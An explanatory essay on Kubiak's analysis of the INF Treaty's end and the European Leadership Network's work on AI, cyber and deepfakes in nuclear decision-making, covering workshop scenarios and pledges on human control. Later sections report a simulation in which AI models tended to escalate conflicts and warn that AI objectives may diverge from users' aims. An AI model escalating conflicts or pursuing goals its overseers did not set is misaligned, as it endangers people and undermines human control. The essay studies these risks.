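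Germany's foreign and defence ministries disagreed about whether to rule out new nuclear missiles in Europe, and so did the parties. Some Christian Democrats wanted to keep every option open, while the Greens and the Left Party wanted Germany to refuse any new American missiles. Two members of the governing coalition, one from each side, separately suggested that Russia move its 9M729s east of the Urals. A Left Party member proposed that a German and South African team inspect the Russian missile and that a Russian and South African team inspect the American launcher.

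Most German politicians liked the idea of a treaty that included China, but few expected one soon. The foreign ministry, which had few options on nuclear weapons, tried to move the discussion towards newer technologies, including cyber and autonomous weapons. In March 2019, it brought together about 300 experts for a conference on these technologies.

Berghofer and Kubiak expected Germany to put NATO unity first and possibly to oppose new nuclear missiles in Europe. They wrote that any deployment of additional American forces in Germany would need a majority vote in the Bundestag. In July 2024, however, the German government announced that it would host American ground-launched missiles, including Tomahawks, without such a vote. The missiles were conventional, so the agreement does not contradict the forecast about nuclear ones.

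### After the treaty

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 and Russia kept the 9M729, so Kubiak had been right to doubt that the threat of withdrawal would work. On 18 August the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss and Kubiak's proposal for an inspection look more sensible, though it did not prove that the Romanian site could launch cruise missiles.

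Her warning that NATO would have no quick military answer also held up. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, told the European Parliament the same in May 2021, according to VCDNP's *Out of Control*. European governments later bought more air defences, partly through the Sky Shield initiative, much as Kubiak had recommended as a fallback.

For several years Russia said it would not be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe. This promise resembled the mutual pledge Kubiak had suggested, but it offered Europe little protection while the 9M729 could reach it from Russian territory. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared that it no longer felt bound by the promise. That October Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that figure is correct,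 the missile's range is more than twice what Russia had admitted. In December 2025 Belarus announced that it was hosting Russia's newer Oreshnik missile.

The prospects for a wider treaty were poor from the start. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2019, the Chinese representative Yang Jiechi rejected extending the INF Treaty to other countries. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, said at the conference that a new agreement could work only if it also covered sea- and air-launched missiles. Yao's statement supports Kubiak's view that a broader ban would be easier to negotiate, though the United States would have had to give up weapons in which it was strongest.

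Kubiak had warned that the loss of the INF Treaty could make it harder to extend New START and to negotiate new agreements, a forecast that proved only partly right. The extension remained in doubt under Trump, but in February 2021 Joe Biden and Putin prolonged the treaty for the full five years it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Kubiak had foreseen an end to limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but the war in Ukraine did more to cause it than the loss of the INF Treaty did.

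## AI and other new technologies in nuclear decisions, 2021

In 2020 the European Leadership Network (ELN) began a project on how new technologies might affect decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kubiak led it, according to the project's web page, *Nuclear and New Technologies*. The funders included the German foreign ministry, which had already turned its attention to such technologies during the INF crisis.

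Policy specialists use the term "emerging and disruptive technologies" for AI, cyber weapons, drones, deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of real people), quantum technology and similar developments. Most researchers had studied these one at a time. The ELN was interested in what it called technological complexity, the combined effect of several technologies on one nuclear decision. It argued that together they create problems that nobody would find by studying each one separately. For example, a deepfake of a foreign president does little harm while officials can phone the real one, but is much more dangerous if a cyberattack has cut the line.

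The project had four strands:

- a review of existing research by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which used 75 English-language sources
- workshops at which practitioners discussed an invented crisis
- a study of methods for making complex decisions, led by the Council on Strategic Risks, an American institute
- proposals for arms control and for reducing risks, led by the Arms Control Association in Washington

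### A worst-case crisis

The ELN and the Oracle Partnership, a British forecasting firm, held a pilot workshop by video call on 15 January 2021. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021) lists nine participants besides the organisers, including Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe; Andrey Kortunov, then head of a Moscow think tank; and Franklin Miller, who had disputed Kubiak's view of Russian motives in the INF crisis. The project's web page mentions 20 practitioners, including former NATO secretaries general. None of the nine had held that post, so the 20 probably include people from other sessions.

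Participants imagined advising a nuclear-armed Western democracy under attack from an autocratic nuclear power. Oracle supplied the technological background by searching patents, product launches and promotional material from the previous five years for developments in drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology. The organisers then used the results to build a deliberately worst-case scenario.

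In one sequence, a non-state group causes a collision between satellites, and nobody knows who is responsible. The damage spreads until much of the world's space capability is gone. Governments put their forces on alert, launch unproven drones to replace the lost sensors and communications, and bring attack drones to higher readiness. Until the replacements are working, either side may believe that it or its enemy has a brief advantage.

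Information then pours in from sources that nobody has used on this scale, and leaders need AI to sort, rank and display it. Malware corrupts the AI and the communications systems, so leaders can no longer tell whether the information they see is accurate. Drones that have lost contact with their operators begin to act alone and may already be fighting one another. One side may decide it is losing and retaliate. The leaders urgently need to talk to each other, but several convincing deepfakes of the enemy leadership appear, each able to hold a rational conversation.

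The sequence makes the idea of technological complexity easy to understand. The loss of the satellites forces both sides to use untested drones, the drones' data force them to rely on AI, and that reliance makes the malware so damaging. The scenario illustrates the ELN's claim but doesn't test it, which would require comparing crises involving several technologies with similar crises involving only one. The scenario also requires many things to go wrong in a single crisis. Patents and advertising are better evidence of what companies hope to sell than of what armed forces will depend on. An exercise like this can reveal failures that planners have overlooked and what experienced people worry about, but not how likely such a crisis is.

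### Trust, miscalculation and the illusion of control

Kubiak was the chief editor of the pilot report. Her co-editors were Sylvia Mishra, who worked on new technology at the ELN, and Graham Stacey, a retired British officer who had held senior NATO posts. The report contains quotations from participants, opinions attributed to "some" of them, and arguments in the editors' own words. Only the editors' arguments are much evidence of Kubiak's views, and she shared responsibility for those with two colleagues.

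The editors expected leaders to find it very hard to decide what to trust. After a drone attack, leaders would have to ask whether someone had ordered it or an algorithm had failed. The editors thought this uncertainty would be much greater than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and imagined an American president trying to tell which of ten contradictory versions of the Soviet leader was real. The comparison is hard to check because American leaders in 1962 were also badly informed. They did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons.

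Some participants thought a planned nuclear attack was less likely than nuclear use through misinterpretation or miscalculation, probably after a conventional war had escalated. Kubiak and colleagues therefore advised analysts to first identify the particular mistakes a leader might make and then look for technologies that could cause them. This approach is practical because nobody could examine every possible combination of technologies.

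Some participants also thought that shorter-range nuclear weapons would be harder to protect from these effects than long-range ones. The editors warned that new technologies could hasten a decision to use these weapons. If no safeguard worked, they wrote, governments might have to consider "removing the risk altogether". They did not explain how, and did not propose withdrawing the weapons, which would be one way. Kubiak had argued in her thesis that NATO should withdraw the B61 bombs in Europe.

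They were undecided about human control. They described the human-in-the-loop principle, the rule that a person, not a machine, makes the decision, as the ultimate safety standard for any crisis. But they wrote that unaided humans could never work at the speed of machines, for instance during a cyberattack. They asked whether governments were creating an illusion of control by adopting the new technologies while reserving the hardest decisions for people. The scenario gives a reason to think so, because its leaders still make the decisions, but corrupted AI has selected what they see.

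The editors' suggestions included more training for leaders, identification codes to help expose deepfakes, and CATALINK, a proposed communications system for leaders in a crisis. They wanted to create a sense of urgency, and compared the danger to a driverless truck that the nuclear community had mistaken for a slow cyclist. Some of the more experienced participants were calmer, and thought governments could deal with the problems once they had the political will or came under enough pressure.

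### Can humans keep pace?

The second workshop, on 22 and 23 March 2021, was much larger. Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey (2021), in *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control*, counted 78 participants on the first day and 69 on the second. The German foreign ministry was the ELN's partner and paid for the event. The discussion led to six recommendations:

- The United States should hold regular talks on strategic stability with Russia, and also with China.
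- People must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Arms control should cover new technologies, and governments should work with the private companies that develop them.
- Governments should agree on responsible behaviour in cyberspace and outer space, and promise not to launch massive cyberattacks on each other's command and control systems.
- Political leaders and the public need to know more about nuclear weapons and the effects of new technologies on them.
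- Governments should look for new solutions that are political as well as technical.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to order, release or hold back its nuclear weapons. An attack on command and control could make a government fear it was about to lose the ability to retaliate.

The workshop did not resolve a tension in the recommendation on human control. According to Mishra and colleagues, participants agreed unanimously that losing human control could be disastrous, but there was also a worry that people would be unable to keep up with the flow of information. Some participants wanted nuclear-armed states to agree to shield nuclear decisions from AI, although the authors thought it nearly impossible to remove new technologies from such decisions. The proposed remedies were better training and closer contact between leaders and technology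 designers, which would help leaders understand the machines but not keep up with them.

Separating the decision to launch from the information behind it makes the problem easier to handle. The decision doesn't have to be made at machine speed. When technical errors in the late 1970s several times made it appear that a large surprise attack on the United States was under way, American commanders held conferences to decide what to do (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022, *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*). But people cannot read all the data from modern sensors, however much time they have, so a leader could have the final say and still depend entirely on what a machine had selected.

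One panel looked for lessons in finance and biotechnology. Participants noted that financial leaders, like nuclear decision-makers, face information overload and use many of the same technologies. The comparison is limited because banks make thousands of similar decisions and can learn from their mistakes, while no living leader has ordered a nuclear strike.

Participants saw clearer benefits for arms control, especially verification. AI can search large collections of images for missile transporters or suspicious military activity, and find connections in data that would otherwise look like noise. Analysts would still choose the questions and prepare the data. Participants also discussed using distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchain, to make records of nuclear material hard to alter. Rival states could share open-source information without revealing their intelligence methods,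 but the data can be expensive for independent researchers.

The INF dispute shows the limits of such tools. Image recognition might have helped to find 9M729 launchers, but the two governments disagreed about the missile's range, which a photograph of a launcher cannot show.

### The younger experts

In September 2021 the ELN held a similar discussion with younger specialists. Its partners included the Younger Generation Leaders Network, to which Kubiak belongs. The ELN announced the resulting report on 7 December on a web page, *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021), which does not name the authors. Kubiak was probably one of them, judging by the Women's Media Center's list of her publications, but it is unclear how much she wrote.

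The younger group identified 12 risks. Several, such as miscalculation and the difficulty of knowing who is behind an attack, had come up in January. Others were mainly about people and politics, including cultural bias, public pressure at home, and poor knowledge of how an adversary makes decisions. The group also worried that governments would use technologies before they were ready. It went further than the January report's illusion of control, warning that officials might not know whether they were in the loop at all, and could believe they were making a decision that a machine had in effect already made.

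Most of the nine remedies were familiar. The group recommended that governments make their intentions clear, keep lines of communication open, reduce bias, train a more diverse group of decision-makers and use existing institutions, and that companies consider the security implications of their inventions. But it also advised against assuming that everybody wants to reduce risks. This seriously complicates the other remedies, since a government that benefits from frightening its rivals may prefer to leave its intentions unclear.

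The Heinrich Boell Foundation's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2022), a summary from one of the funders, states that the workshop showed nuclear deterrence remains precarious. This is an overstatement, because a discussion can only show that these specialists thought so.

### Technologies that encourage restraint

The Livermore laboratory published a more balanced study with the ELN in February 2022. Durkalec and colleagues thanked Kubiak and others for comments on drafts, though this doesn't mean she agreed with the result. They considered five decisions a leader might face in an escalating regional war: whether to make nuclear threats, whether to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, how to respond if the enemy did, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to begin an all-out nuclear war. They found possible risks and benefits at every stage.

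Better intelligence and analysis could relieve the pressure to act hastily. A dense defence network using AI and swarms of interceptors could convince an enemy that a very limited nuclear attack would fail. Kubiak had discussed this approach, called deterrence by denial, in her thesis. Cyberattacks and precise conventional missiles might also let a leader achieve the aims of a nuclear strike without using nuclear weapons.

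A country could use AI to find targets, hypersonic missiles (fast, manoeuvrable weapons) with small nuclear warheads to hit them, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons to disable the enemy's defences. Early in a war, this combination might tempt the country's leader to strike first, but after an enemy nuclear attack it might allow a smaller and less escalatory reply.

Some of the supposed benefits are doubtful. A large cyberattack, which a government might see as an alternative to nuclear war, could provoke one if it damaged the enemy's command and control. Participants in the March workshop had wanted governments to rule out such attacks.

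Durkalec and colleagues accepted the ELN's central claim about technologies in combination, but not that the combined effects must be harmful. They also thought that political, military and moral considerations might matter more than technology. Because they reasoned about hypothetical wars, their study cannot show whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. But it does show that the pilot workshop's grim outcome depended a good deal on the choice of a worst case.

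### The ELN's later work

The ELN continued the work after Kubiak moved on. The ELN's page still listed her as project lead in spring 2026, but other people wrote the later reports. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, cited the pilot report as the project's first iteration and kept its six technologies. They left out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles are already as fast.

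They designed a framework for governments to examine their own nuclear command and control. It sorts the dangers into those that come from the technology, from the people who operate it and from relations between states. Operators may trust a machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or they may reject good advice because they cannot see how the machine reached it. Bianco and Paul proposed guardrails against these dangers, such as training and public pledges, and a checklist of questions for governments less willing to adopt the guardrails.

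A government can start using the framework immediately, without negotiating with anyone. Durkalec and colleagues had also recommended unilateral steps, which was sensible when the prospects for arms control were poor. But a government that examines its own systems in secret gives its rivals no reassurance.

The European Leadership Network's *ELN workshop report* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop on whether experimental AI tools could improve decisions and reduce nuclear risks. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) examines how human and machine biases affect each other. According to the ELN's summary, these biases can interact in ways that increase risk.

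Saltini (2025) dealt with AI alone in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*. She distinguished the rule-based programs that governments have used in nuclear command and control since the Cold War from newer systems that learn from data. The newer systems can present false results as fact, and even their designers cannot fully explain how they reach an answer. They are also vulnerable to cyberattack, and their objectives may not match their users' aims. She saw most promise in narrow uses with human oversight and backup systems, and proposed that no AI failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

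Saltini cited a January 2024 simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts. AI has improved so much since then that the simulation is weak evidence about current models. But her concern about human oversight would still apply to better models, because people are more likely to stop checking a system that is usually right. She also warned that manipulated data could mislead those who verify arms control agreements, a danger for the uses of AI that the March workshop favoured.

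### Promises of human control

Governments have since made promises close to the workshop's second recommendation. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was for a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of these weapons. Saltini found similar language in a non-binding document from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The three Western powers and Pakistan supported the document. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

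In February 2023, an American declaration on military AI included a similar commitment, but the United States removed it that November. American officials said in confidence that some countries feared the wording would appear to legitimise nuclear weapons. By September 2024, 55 states had endorsed the revised declaration.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later. Russia had made no comparable statement by February 2025, although Saltini reported that Russian experts agreed human judgement should remain central.

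The American-Chinese statement is narrower than the Western one because it covers only the decision itself. A government could honour it while letting AI filter the warnings and suggest the responses, the stages at which the pilot scenario went wrong. The Western wording addresses this danger better because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, but it doesn't define how much a person must understand or check to be in control. In 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces, General Anthony Cotton, wanted to use AI to collect and process data faster while keeping a human in the loop.

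Saltini noted that there is no simple way to verify such promises. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how far a president relies on software than to count missiles. She urged the EU to bring AI into discussions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 2026, Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala argued in a commentary listed by the European Leadership Network that the treaty's members could no longer ignore emerging technologies.
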